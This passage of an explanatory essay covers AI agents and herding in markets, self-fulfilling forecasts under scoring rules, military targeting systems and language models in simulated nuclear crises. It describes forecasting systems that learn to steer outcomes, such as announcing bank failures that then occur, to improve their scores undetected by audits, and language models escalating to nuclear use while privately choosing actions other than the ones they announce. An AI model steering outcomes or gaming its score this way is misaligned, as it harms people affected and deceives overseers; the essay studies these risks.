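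Hall's two statements are compatible because he described the market as it was in the first and what agents could do to it in the second. The Bank has not announced finding AI agents herding in a real market. The changes are in how many firms use agents and how much the agents may do.

The Bank of England published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on 26 November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the committee's concern that AI agents at different firms may respond to similar information, move deposits and investments faster, and leave less time to deal with a shortage of cash. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended. The committee still thinks firms make only limited use of such agents in functions vital to the financial system. The report also finds that AI is deepening firms' dependence on shared technology and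 a few outside suppliers, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Britská centrální banka varovala před riziky investic do AI pro finanční trhy*.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, also warned in November that greater reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87 per cent of the people the Federal Reserve consulted for its stability report named AI as an important risk. But they pointed to cyberattacks, how AI companies borrow, and the chance that disappointing AI profits would drag down share prices, so the figure is little evidence about herding.

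Owning the same AI shares is a more immediate source of correlated losses than any trading program. The Bank of England estimates that AI-related companies make up slightly more than half the value of the S&P 500, according to Aktuálně.cz. Investors with otherwise different views therefore own many of the same shares. Jane Street lost money this way in July, when the fall in AI shares forced Situational Awareness to sell.

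For AI agents themselves, the best figures come from a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Business Quarter gives these shares of the firms that answered the full survey:

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within set restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
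| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm can appear in more than one row. The survey covers financial services in general, so an agent that acts within restrictions might be answering customers' letters rather than trading. It also counts firms instead of money, and one large market maker could matter more than hundreds of small lenders. To judge the danger of herding, the Bank would need to know how much trading the agents do, how much borrowed money funds it, and how many of the agents run on the same model.

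## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A widely read forecast can start a rush to sell even when no trading programs are involved. If a trusted oracle announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may take out their money, and the bank may fail because they did. The forecast then counts as another accurate one in the oracle's record. Dubarle saw people's reactions as an obstacle to a governing machine, while the modern worry is that a machine could learn to exploit those reactions.

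### Forecasts that agree with their own effects

Suppose that announcing a probability p makes an event happen with probability f(p). The forecast is self-consistent, and therefore accurate, if

p = f(p)

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f. Announcing an eclipse doesn't affect whether it happens, so only one forecast of it is right. When people react to a forecast, at least one self-consistent forecast exists as long as the true probability changes without jumps as the announced one changes. If each extra percentage point in the announcement always moves the true probability by less than one point, there is exactly one, but stronger reactions can produce several.

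Suppose the oracle announces the probability that a bank will fail. If it announces less than 30 per cent, depositors ignore it, and the bank fails with probability 5 per cent. If it announces 30 per cent or more, they panic, and the bank fails with probability 99 per cent. The only accurate announcements are therefore 5 per cent and 99 per cent.

In the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, the forecaster could not change the true probability. Now that probability depends on the announcement, so the expected score is

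(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The second term is smallest when the event is nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to, and the forecaster can influence whether it happens.

| Announced chance of failure | True chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.0700 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.2500 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

Lower scores are better, so a system that chooses what to announce to minimise its score will give a 99 per cent chance of failure and ruin the bank. If it did this to a hundred such banks, about 99 would fail instead of five, even though it had not misstated the risk to any of them.

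If calm depositors left the bank with only a 0.5 per cent chance of failing, announcing that figure would score about 0.005, so the same system would keep the bank safe. Because the score rewards certainty, the system would help sound banks and harm slightly shaky ones.

An auditor could not detect this by checking the system's accuracy. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to build predictors that influence events and whose forecasts cannot be distinguished from the true outcomes by a broad class of practical tests. The auditor would need to know what happens to similar banks when nobody publishes a forecast.

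Some forecasts defeat themselves instead. Suppose a health authority does nothing if the announced risk of an epidemic is below 40 per cent, and the epidemic then happens with probability 70 per cent. If the announced risk is 40 per cent or more, the authority closes schools and the probability falls to 10 per cent, so no announcement is accurate. Announcing exactly 40 per cent gives the best expected score, 0.18, because it is just enough to close the schools, but it is four times the true risk.

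A forecast may therefore score poorly because it was a useful warning. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that looks wrong afterwards because governments acted on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that influencing the outcome is sometimes the purpose of a prediction, as when a doctor predicts an illness in order to prevent it.

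### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its usual mathematical form. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In one of their examples, a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Most earlier machine learning research had assumed that the world would stay the same after people started using a model.

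Engineers usually respond to a changing world by retraining the model on newer data. But if the model caused the change, the retrained model will cause another. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. They call it optimal if no other model would score better, counting the effects that each model would have. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that stability can be judged in hindsight from the data the model produced, whereas optimality depends on what would have happened under a different model.

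In the bank example, 5 per cent and 99 per cent are both stable, but only 99 per cent is optimal. An optimal forecast need not even be accurate. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose chance of landing heads depends on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, that chance is

f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5)

The only stable forecast is 75 per cent, which is accurate and has an expected score of 0.1875. The optimal forecast is about 83 per cent. With that forecast, the coin lands heads only 77 per cent of the time, but the expected score improves to 0.1833. Exaggerating makes the result a little more certain, which improves the score by more than the inaccuracy worsens it.

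Retraining leads to a stable model if the model's influence is weak enough and the penalty for errors has a suitable shape. Otherwise the model may never settle. In the epidemic example, if the system announced a 10 per cent chance, epidemics would follow 70 per cent of the time. Retrained on that result, it would announce 70 per cent, epidemics would follow 10 per cent of the time, and the next forecast would return to 10 per cent.

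A stable result can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that look for stable models arrive at the model with the worst score. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field looks for methods that produce models that work well in the conditions they create. That is a sensible aim for an engineer, but a model could meet it by causing banks to fail and predicting those failures correctly.

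### Why a better scoring rule does not solve the problem

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score that developers use to train language models on text. But the proofs assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who stated it openly, and finds it in most work since.

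Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that without this assumption, proper rules can reward an expert for manipulating the world. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, treat a forecast as honest if the expert still believes it after taking account of its effects. They proved that, for any strictly proper rule, there are situations where only one forecast is honest and a different one gets a better expected score. In situations drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

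The Brier score can give an expert an incentive to announce a forecast other than 20 per cent, even when that is the only honest forecast and the true probability changes in a straight line with the announcement.

| Change in true probability for each point announced | Best-scoring announcement | True probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 points | 16.3% | 19.6% |
| 0.2 points | 10% | 18% |
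| 0.3 points | 0% | 14% |

In the last row, the expert gives the event no chance, although it happens about one time in seven. An insurer who believed this forecast would charge nothing to cover a serious risk. The forecast improves the expert's expected score only slightly, from 0.16 to 0.14.

Oesterheld and colleagues also found a limit on the error. For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, the best-scoring announcement differs from the true probability by at most the announcement's distance from 50 per cent, multiplied by how much the true probability moves for each point of change in the announcement. If it moves by at most a tenth of a point, the error can't exceed five percentage points. A forecaster with few followers therefore has little reason to distort its answers, at least if it answers one question at a time.

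On yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error as small as anyone likes, provided the designer knows how strongly the forecast could influence the outcome. But the stakes would have to vary enormously with the forecast. An expert might lose a fortune for an error near 67 per cent and a few pennies for the same error near 50. With three or more possible outcomes, every proper scoring rule leaves some error, which grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence.

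The researchers also simulated 948 random situations with five outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.1 from the true probabilities, about the same error as wrongly moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. Because the situations were artificial, the figure is weak evidence of how large the errors would be in a real market.

Even a rule that made every forecast nearly accurate would not save the bank, because the expert would still have to choose between forecasting 5 and 99 per cent, and the rule would favour one of them.

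Conditional questions can still reward false forecasts, because only the forecast for the chosen option gets a score. Suppose a minister asks how likely a bread shortage is with an export ban and without one, and the true chances are 30 per cent with the ban and 95 per cent without it. An honest forecaster leads the minister to impose the ban, and expects a Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster that falsely says 97 per cent for the ban, but gives the true figure for the other option, leads the minister to reject the ban. It expects a lower, and so better, score of 0.0475, and nobody finds out that its forecast for the ban was false because the ban is never imposed. Oesterheld and colleagues credit Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm with showing in 2010 that proper scoring rules can encourage this kind of misreporting.

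Another proposal is to score the system only on forecasts that nobody has read, so that influence can't improve its score.

### Whether training produces a system that steers

The discussion so far assumes a system that deliberately picks the announcement with the best expected score. Most of the worry about oracles depends on whether training for accuracy would produce such a system.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), published on LessWrong, is the best-known introduction to the dispute. A company is building a general prediction machine. An intern points out that several predictions might each come true if the machine announced them, so it would need some way to choose between them. A mathematician replies that the machine adjusts its answers to resemble what has happened rather than planning to be right, and that its forecasts might cycle without settling.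 An economist compares the machine to a betting market, in which a person who can secretly cause a surprising event profits by betting on it first. Parts of the machine might likewise gain influence by causing events that the other parts could not foresee. Demski later wrote that he was very uncertain and did not fully endorse any character's view.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, defended the more reassuring view and offered money for a clear story of how things could go wrong. He argued that the machine's model of the world might include a box that makes predictions, but the machine need not identify that box as itself. To work out the effects of its next answer, the machine would have to simulate itself producing that answer, including the simulation, and so on without end. In practice it would probably use a rough guess.

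One reader objected that this depends on the data. The machine can't affect the answers to training questions that were settled long ago, but if it makes live forecasts and learns from the results, a version that accounts for its own influence could score better. Maxwell conceded that this might be true of reinforcement learning, but said he meant ordinary training on past data.

Oesterheld and colleagues make the distinction precise in an appendix. Training on outcomes usually moves each forecast partway towards what happened, much as the market-making program moved its estimates towards its rewards. After a failure, training raises the forecast probability of failure because a higher number would have scored better given that outcome, not because the forecast helped to cause it. Under suitable conditions, the forecasts settle on a self-consistent value, but not necessarily the best-scoring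 one.

In the bank example, a system that starts with a forecast of 20 per cent will therefore usually settle near 5 per cent, and the bank is no worse off. But if it starts at 50 per cent, the natural forecast for a system with no information, almost every bank fails and the forecast settles near 99 per cent. The system then ruins banks as surely as one that schemed to do so, although it has never compared the two outcomes.

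A Q-learning system would instead try every announcement and learn that 99 per cent scores best, regardless of where it started. Other kinds of reinforcement learning have the same tendency if they treat the forecast as an action and the score as its reward.

A commenter on John_Maxwell's post described a case between these two. Put in terms of banks, the system announces "survives" or "fails" with the probability it assigns to each outcome. If it announces survival, the bank survives 99 per cent of the time, but if it announces failure, the bank always fails. The system treats outcomes as unaffected by its announcements, and each round of retraining resets its probabilities to the latest observed frequencies. The probability it assigns to survival therefore falls by 1 per cent of its value each round. If it starts at 90 per cent, it drops below half after 59 rounds and continues towards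 zero. The system thus drifts towards forecasting failure, the more reliable self-fulfilling forecast, even though it does not search for such forecasts.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran small experiments on forecasts that affect what they forecast. In one, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers, both zero on average, so the most accurate forecast for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first would be exactly zero in the next round, which made it easy to predict. The program could therefore improve its score in the next round by making a less accurate forecast in the current one.

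Programs trained by the ordinary method almost never did this. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with altered copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to sacrifice accuracy in one round to make the next easier. The score they were meant to minimise had not changed, but the selection between copies favoured those that had made their own future predictable.

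Q-learning sometimes did something similar in a related game, even when the researchers set it to maximise only the immediate reward. In three of five runs, it kept choosing the action that increased its later rewards. The researchers also simulated a news service that predicts what its readers will click on. With population-based training, the service's predictions became accurate sooner, but its readers' interests also changed faster and further.

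These experiments are small and six years old. Recent work on performative prediction is mostly mathematical, and no one seems to have directly tested a current language model that is rewarded on live questions its answers can sway. Such a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could build a simulated town with a bank, make exact copies of it as Tran and Yu did with markets, and compare the model's answers when depositors will read them with its answers when they won't. If the answers differed by more than honest forecasting required, the model would be steering the outcome.

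I think the mathematician in the story is mostly right about how developers train forecasting systems today, and the intern is right about what could happen next. Forecasting start-ups train largely on old questions, whose outcomes are fixed, and few people act on the answers that bots give in contests, so models get little reward for influencing outcomes. The danger would grow if a company sold live forecasts to thousands of clients and kept whichever version of its model had the best record. The company might regard this as ordinary quality control, but it would be selecting versions partly by their effects on outcomes, much as population-based training does. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a trained model may pursue a different objective in new situations from the one its training rewarded, so a safe training method does not guarantee a safe model.

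### How much published forecasts move people

The strength of these effects depends on how much people respond to forecasts. The first good evidence comes from elections. Until a reform in 2005, voters in some French overseas territories voted after exit polls from mainland France had revealed the probable winner. Rebecca Morton, Daniel Muller, Lionel Page and Benno Torgler used this change in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (2015) to estimate that knowing the exit poll results reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points. They also found that those who did vote were more likely to back the expected winner.

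Economic forecasts also affect behaviour. In *How Do Expectations about the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?* (2020), Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different professional forecasts of the chance of a recession. The forecasts changed people's spending plans, share purchases and expectations for their own finances. If enough people spend less because they expect a recession, they make one more likely, although an experiment on a few thousand people can't show how much more.

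Credit ratings are closer to the bank example, because a rating is a judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1982 the rating agency Moody's began adding numbers to its letter grades, so that a company rated A might become A1 or A3, though nothing had changed at the companies. Tony Tang found in *Information Asymmetry and Firms' Credit Market Access* (2009) that companies with the better numbers could borrow more cheaply than those with the worse ones. They also took on more long-term debt and invested more. Part of the effect may have come from lenders learning something true about the companies. But cheaper loans also make a company safer, so a good rating helps to make the company more likely to repay.

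The effect can be much more severe when contracts are tied to the rating. In September 2008 agencies downgraded the American insurer AIG, and its contracts obliged it to hand over billions of dollars in additional collateral that it could not easily find. The government rescued it within days. AIG's problems came from disastrous bets on mortgages, but the downgrades helped determine when it ran out of cash.

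*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Gustavo Manso, 2013) presents a model in which a small piece of bad news can cause a sudden collapse even when the agency's ratings are accurate, because a lower rating raises the borrower's costs, which justifies a still lower rating. Manso argues that agencies should therefore consider how a rating affects the borrower's survival as well as whether it is accurate. That would save the bank in the example, but it would also let a private company decide which borrowers to treat leniently.

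Central banks use forecasts to influence people on purpose. Refet Gürkaynak, Brian Sack and Eric Swanson found in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (2005) that the Federal Reserve's statements about the future affected longer-term interest rates much more than its decisions about the current rate. Economists call such statements Delphic, after the Greek oracle, if they only forecast what the central bank will do, and Odyssean, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast, if they promise it. The comparison with an AI forecaster is imperfect because the Federal Reserve sets the rate it is talking about.

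The most relevant case may be the Zestimate, the American property site Zillow's automatic estimate of a home's value. Runshan Fu, Ginger Zhe Jin and Meng Liu studied it in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (2022), using updates to Zillow's algorithm that changed the estimates for reasons unrelated to the homes. Sellers and buyers responded to the new estimates, and the algorithm then responded to the prices they agreed on. An error could therefore reinforce itself. But each response was smaller than the change that caused it, so disturbances faded in the researchers' simulations.

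I suspect that usually only one self-consistent forecast exists, because most people have other information and concerns. Bank runs are different because each depositor has a reason to do what the others do. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modelled bank runs in 1983 and showed how deposit insurance can prevent them. Insured depositors have little reason to withdraw their money, whatever the forecast, so the forecast has much less effect on the bank.

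### Who could use this influence

An owner could profit from a self-fulfilling forecast even if the system had no tendency to steer. A hedge fund with a trusted oracle might bet against the bank's shares and then publish the 99 per cent forecast instead of the 5 per cent one. An investigator would find the forecast accurate, and to prove manipulation would need evidence that the fund knew about both answers and chose the profitable one.

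The fund would have to give up some secrecy. A trader must keep its forecast private to profit from better information in the way Kyle described, but the fund could influence depositors only by publishing its forecast, and only if people trusted its reputation. It would therefore have to trade first and publish afterwards, and each time it did, other traders would have more reason to watch what it bought before an announcement.

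A company that sells its forecasts has more of this influence than one that keeps them private, because its clients already act on them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* mentions a related idea by Moritz Hardt and colleagues called performative power, which measures how far a firm can change people's behaviour through its algorithm. Performative power would be a better guide to a forecasting company's importance than its accuracy or market share. The company could estimate it by giving some clients a slightly different forecast and watching what they do, though a regulator might reasonably object.

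Competition reduces the influence of any one forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues modelled a prediction market and found that when each trader has only a small weight in the price, the price ends up close to a self-consistent forecast, and no trader gains much by moving it away. But competition doesn't determine which self-consistent forecast the market reaches. If most traders get their opinions from the same model, that model has their combined weight in the price.

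## How data analysis influences strategic decisions, and whether a lead lasts

A market price combines the opinions of thousands of traders, but a handful of people may decide whether a country goes to war. If they all rely on the same analysis, they may not hear a competing one. An analytic system can therefore have more influence over a government than over a market, even if its strategic forecasts are no better than its financial ones.

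### How a system gains influence over a decision

Suppose a defence ministry receives 10,000 reports a day and its staff have time to read 100. A program that picks the 100 also determines which 9,900 go unread. If it ranks reports of troop movements above notes of diplomats' conversations, the minister may learn of every tank near the border but miss an offer to negotiate. Every report the minister reads could be true, and reading them more carefully would not reveal what was left out.

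The program may also rank the possible responses. Officials can pick the third on the list, but they are unlikely to consider one that the designers left out. The ranking depends on judgements the designers made long before the crisis. To rank a quick air strike against a slow blockade, for example, they must have decided how much a week's delay matters compared with civilian deaths.

Speed adds to the pressure to check reports less. If one army's commanders can act on a report within ten minutes, an opponent who spends an hour checking may find that the target has moved or that its own forces are under attack. Both sides then face this pressure, even if neither wanted to fight at that pace.

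Officials may also follow a recommendation they think is wrong because of how others will judge them afterwards. Suppose an official expects 2 units of blame for following a mistaken recommendation and 10 for overruling a correct one. If the official thinks the system is wrong with probability *q*, the expected blame is 2*q* for following it and 10(1 − *q*) for overruling it. Overruling is safer for the official's career only if *q* is above 10/12, or about 83 per cent. An official who is 75 per cent sure that the system is wrong will therefore be tempted to follow it.

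### Automation bias among cadets

People may also trust a system too much even when they don't fear blame. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) defines automation bias in the usual way, as a tendency to rely too heavily on automation. A person may miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm, or follow a machine's bad advice. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. The paper's example is the American warship *USS Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

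Better systems can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. An alert reviewer catches 80 of the mistakes, and 20 get through. An improved system makes only 10 mistakes, but the reviewer has grown used to agreeing with it and catches only two, so eight get through. The system's mistakes have fallen by 90 per cent, but the mistakes that get through have fallen by only 60 per cent.

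Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to find out how future officers compare with civilians. Each cadet tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Because some cadets had a human adviser, the researchers could separate trust in machines from willingness to take any advice. They compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries who had done the same task earlier.

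The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust than the public, plausibly because West Point teaches its students about AI and high-stakes decisions, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove this. The public also took the test earlier, when people had less experience of AI. The experiment is encouraging about training but provides little evidence about behaviour in combat. The cadets were volunteers who typically spent 12 minutes on a survey for a tiny amount of course credit, with no superior waiting for their answers.

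### The Soviet computer that measured the balance of power

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a computer model to warn of an American nuclear attack. Its name, RYAN or VRYAN, came from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The best account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review for the White House that the American government released in 2015 with parts blacked out. The Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews.

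The model went into service in 1979 with a database of 40,000 weighted items. The Board did not know the individual items, but reported that they covered the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves.

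The program reduced all of this to a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical: below this, the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The KGB reportedly sent results each month to the Politburo, the small committee that ran the country. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the Politburo that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly blacked-out passage also mentions a Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. The blacked-out parts hide who made this claim and how reliable the source was.

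A single score can hide how much it depends on the weights given to its parts. Suppose the model had only two parts, with the Soviet Union scoring 60 for military strength and 30 for its economy. Equal weights would give a score of 45. Giving the economy 70 per cent of the weight would lower the score to 39, below the critical line, even though nothing in either country had changed.

The greater weakness was the KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. They could not test this with more data on steel production or currency reserves, because such data measure what a country can do, not what its leaders intend. The United States had not attacked the Soviet Union when it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949.

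The KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing for war. Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that because Moscow had asked for alarming reports, officers there sent them without believing them. These reports gave Moscow more evidence for its fears. The self-fulfilling forecasts discussed earlier change the outcome, but this forecast also distorted the evidence that could have shown it was wrong.

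### How much the model mattered

The Board says it is unclear how much the model influenced the Politburo. It found no evidence that Soviet leaders had made contingency plans based on the scores, and the model apparently had no connection to military plans. The Board suggested that the leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers, might have taken the scores seriously because the numbers seemed scientific and the strategic balance was hard to judge.

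Soviet fears also had a basis in fact. Only about 15 to 18 per cent of the country's missile submarines were usually at sea, and its bombers would have needed hours or days to prepare. The Soviets calculated that the new American missiles that arrived in Europe in late 1983 cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. American simulations that imitated the Soviet model suggested that, after a surprise attack, surviving Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that Soviet plans required. The model may therefore have measured vulnerability fairly well, but the assumption about American intentions turned that weakness into a reason to expect war.

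The error was dangerous because Soviet military doctrine held that the side that launched a massive nuclear strike first would have an overwhelming advantage. In November 1983, NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviet Union responded with measures previously seen only in real crises, such as putting aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The officers in charge of the exercise did not respond with an alert of their own. The Board thinks they were right, but notes that they acted on instinct because nobody had told them what the Soviet measures might mean.

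Historians still dispute how frightened Soviet leaders were. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that spent 12 years trying to get the review released, considers the review the strongest evidence that the war scare was real. Critics have described research on the subject as "an echo chamber of inadequate research and misguided analysis" that repeatedly relies on the same thin evidence. One critic, the historian Simon Miles, argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet-bloc leaders did not think Able Archer was cover for an attack.

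American documents from the time support both sides. John McMahon, then acting head of the CIA, wrote in early 1984 that Soviet leaders had used international tension before to mobilise their people, and they certainly wanted to stop the new missiles. President Ronald Reagan, however, wondered whether they were truly afraid and said he would like to discuss it with them face to face, according to the National Security Archive (2013). The Archive thinks the Soviets were both posturing and afraid. That seems reasonable, since "the Soviets" included many officials who need not have agreed.

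The case is therefore weak evidence that a computer nearly caused a nuclear war, but better evidence that a powerful state will pay for an enormous data-gathering system and give its leaders a monthly score from it without testing the assumption the score depends on.

American analysts made a different mistake in 1984, when they confidently told Reagan that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of war. The Board wanted them to list the main explanations and give each one a probability and an estimate of the damage if the United States wrongly rejected it. Suppose there was an 80 per cent chance that the alarm was propaganda and a 20 per cent chance that it was real. If treating real alarm as propaganda would do 100 units of damage and treating propaganda as real alarm would do 5, the expected damage is 20 from dismissing the alarm and 4 from taking it seriously. Caution would then be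 sensible, even though the alarm was probably propaganda. A Brier score would leave out the damage, because it measures only the accuracy of the probabilities.

### The Maven Smart System

The main American descendant of such systems, the Maven Smart System, looks for targets instead of scoring the balance of power. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* traces it to Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to analyse drone video with machine learning. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir went on to build the current system.

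According to Palantir, Maven combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radar and intercepted communications. It draws yellow boxes on a map or image around possible targets, and blue ones around friendly forces and places that troops must not hit. Another part of the program recommends an aircraft or other weapon for each target. Maven therefore selects what commanders see and ranks their possible responses.

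Use of Maven has spread quickly. In 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to give it to thousands of users at five major commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Tom's Hardware put the number of active users above 20,000 in March 2026. By September more than 100,000 personnel used it, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), though the two figures may not count users the same way. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make Maven a permanent programme with stable funding.

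The head of the American agency that analyses satellite images said that month that Maven could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. An army corps with about 20 people reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At 1,000 recommendations an hour, 20 people dividing the work equally could spend 72 seconds on each. Maven's reported use has been slower. In the war with Iran in 2026, American forces reportedly used it to process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Twenty people working without a break could have given each target almost half an hour. The number of people who reviewed the targets does not seem to be public.

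Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026) reports that Palantir says people choose and approve every target, and that United Nations experts have warned about the legal and ethical risks of autonomous target selection, especially with biased data. Even if Palantir's claim is true, much of the decision may still be left to the software, because the person who approves a target may know about it only through Maven. An outsider would need to know how often people reject recommendations, and how often the rejected ones were wrong, to judge how much control people have. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published these figures.

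Commanders can also make the most important choice before the system recommends anything, by deciding how certain it must be. Israel's army used a program called Lavender in Gaza to search databases of suspected fighters. Early reports claimed operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, those commanders are responsible for the results, even where a junior officer approved the strike.

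Maven also gives its supplier, Palantir, a strong position, because the Pentagon will find it harder to leave as Maven replaces more of its older analysis systems. It has already replaced "six, eight, ten" of them, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Officers save time by not having to move between systems, but they also lose a chance to notice when two systems disagree.

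### Language models in the armed forces

Language models now let people question such data in ordinary words, summarise reports and draft plans. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In December it opened a website, GenAI.mil, where staff could use a version of Google's Gemini for everyday work. Most of that work probably has little to do with combat. But the *Washington Post* reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's Claude, used within Maven, had helped to suggest targets in Iran and rank them by importance.

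Public evidence about these uses comes mainly from officials, companies and unnamed sources. It shows that the armed forces have the models, but not how much the models' answers have changed commanders' decisions.

A dispute early in 2026 tested how much power a model's supplier has over a state. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. A supplier could try to set conditions, but the Pentagon already had contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors. Palantir may be harder to replace than any single language model, because the connections to the data are built into its Maven system.

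### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers cannot ethically test AI advice in a real nuclear crisis, so they use games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

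On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic pressure and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To imitate an accident, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, without telling the opponent it was accidental.

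In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for battlefields. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a nuclear attack on the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents reduced their level of violence after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
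|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the games. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme nuclear action, and a simulated accident turned it into all-out war. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used them in every game with one.

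The way the models played is alarming, but the game's rules encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, so a player that made a concession while its opponent did not would lose ground. A side that gained enough territory won outright. Nuclear fighting destroyed forces on both sides, but a model, unlike a real leader, did not have to deal with deaths, voters or a ruined country. Payne had also described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. A person who wanted to win this game might also use nuclear weapons in it, as people do in computer games, without being willing to use them in life.

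Payne had no human players for comparison, but *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with national-security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on much of the general approach, but the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices changed significantly with the scenario. The study is better evidence than Payne's of a difference between people and machines, but it tested older models.

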